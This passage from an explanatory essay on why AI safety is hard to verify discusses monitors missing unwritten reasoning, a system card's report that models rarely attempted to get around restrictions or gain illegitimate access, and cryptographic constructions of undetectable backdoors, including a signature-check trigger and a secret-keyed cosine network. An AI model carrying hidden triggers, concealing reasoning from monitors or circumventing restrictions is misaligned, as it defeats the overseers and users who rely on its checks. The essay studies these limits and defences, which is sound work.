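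The problem may get worse for reasons unrelated to any model's motives. GPT-6 Astra is a looped Transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers several times, which lets it do more of its reasoning before writing anything. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts said they were less worried about GPT-6 Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could not read any of a model's reasoning.

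Companies also make claims about motives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions contained attempts to get around restrictions or gain illegitimate access to a service, and that these attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any independent goal. The claim about purpose is harder to verify than the count. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises two objections to an earlier assessment: monitors miss any reasoning that a model does not write down, and evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. Both objections apply to any motive that investigators infer mainly from what a model wrote.

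### Hidden behaviour that efficient tests cannot find

Better tools may overcome many of these problems, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient test can detect some kinds of hidden behaviour. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm plants a *backdoor*, which lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by making tiny changes to it. The model seems normal to everyone else.

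All the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently. Cryptographers widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.

| How the firm plants the backdoor | Assumption | What no efficient test can do without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a signature check to any classifier | One-way functions exist: they are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Find an input on which the original and altered models differ |
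| Tampers with the random weights of a network with one layer of cosine units | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard in the worst case | Tell the altered model from an honest one, even with all the weights and training data |
| Tampers with the random weights of a network with one layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron | Finding a certain faint pattern in random data (sparse PCA) is hard | Tell the altered model from an honest one, even with all the weights |

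A digital signature is a code that only someone with the secret key can produce but that anyone can check. In the first construction, the altered model reads part of each input as a message and part as its signature, and changes its answer whenever the signature is valid. A tester who tries ordinary inputs has practically no chance of finding a valid signature. Someone who inspects the weights may notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide, but still cannot produce a valid signature without the key.

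In the cosine construction, the weights do not give the backdoor away. The honest model gives one of two answers according to the sign of

w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m))

where *x* is the input and the training algorithm chooses each *g* at random. The dishonest firm draws each *g* from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding the key to *x* then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and so reverses the answer. Anyone who could efficiently tell these weights from honest ones could also solve lattice problems on which much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers depends.

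The backdoor results that hold even when an inspector can see the weights concern small networks of a special kind. Goldwasser and colleagues present them as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that most networks receive. They do show that anyone can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but doesn't change under ordinary further training. Retraining a suspicious model is therefore not guaranteed to remove a backdoor.

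A company that trained its own assistant has less to fear from these backdoors, because they require a dishonest trainer and there is no evidence that ordinary training hides behaviour in this way. Goldwasser and colleagues think that even deliberate attacks through corrupted training data would probably be detectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) also argues that such attacks have no cryptographic protection. But if the assumptions hold, the company cannot argue that an efficient test with access to the full weights would always find whatever a model conceals. The proofs do not rule out a search with unlimited computing time, but nobody could run one.

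The signature construction also shows how internal evidence could succeed where testing fails. Carlsmith mentions the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored, as an example of an input that developers cannot create. A policy could behave well until someone showed it those factors. Developers could not trigger the change in a test, but a person who understood the weights might see that the policy was checking for the factors.

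### What Rice's theorem leaves possible

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, from 1953, as a more general reason why nobody could ever prove an AI system safe. The theorem covers properties of a program's behavior rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

Suppose, for example, that a procedure could determine whether any given program ever orders a server. We could take any program, disable its ordering commands, and add an instruction to order a server once it finishes. The new program would order a server if and only if the original finishes, so the procedure could also be used to determine whether any given program ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

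The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs, but not a proof about one particular program. A program that only prints today's date never orders a server, and anyone can prove this from its code. A checking procedure can also avoid the difficulty by sometimes answering "don't know", as long as developers use only the programs it approves.

Rice's theorem is even less of an obstacle for a model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its input. Such a model computes each word in a fixed number of steps, so in principle someone could check its response to every possible input. In practice there are far too many inputs to check. If the model reads up to 1,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs of the maximum length alone. Goldwasser and colleagues' results concern this difficulty, the amount of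 computation that checking requires. An agent with unlimited memory and running time is more like the programs in Rice's theorem, but it is still a single program, and developers can design it to make proofs about it easier.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a modest example of such a design. The bank can average the classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of an application, instead of using its answer to the original. They prove that small changes to the application then have little effect on the result, even if a dishonest firm trained the classifier. This disables any backdoor that depends on sufficiently small changes, and the bank does not need to know whether there is one. However, a firm that knew how much the bank altered the copies could design a backdoor that needed larger changes.

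Proving the disposition claim would also require a precise definition of seeking power. "Never uses the purchasing tool" is easy to define, but the company could guarantee it by removing the tool, which would restrict the assistant without showing anything about its disposition. "Never tries to gain access that its operators have not authorised" is closer to the claim, but whether an action counts depends on what the operators meant and on what the action would do outside the model. Even a new paradigm that made AI systems much easier to understand would not supply this definition.
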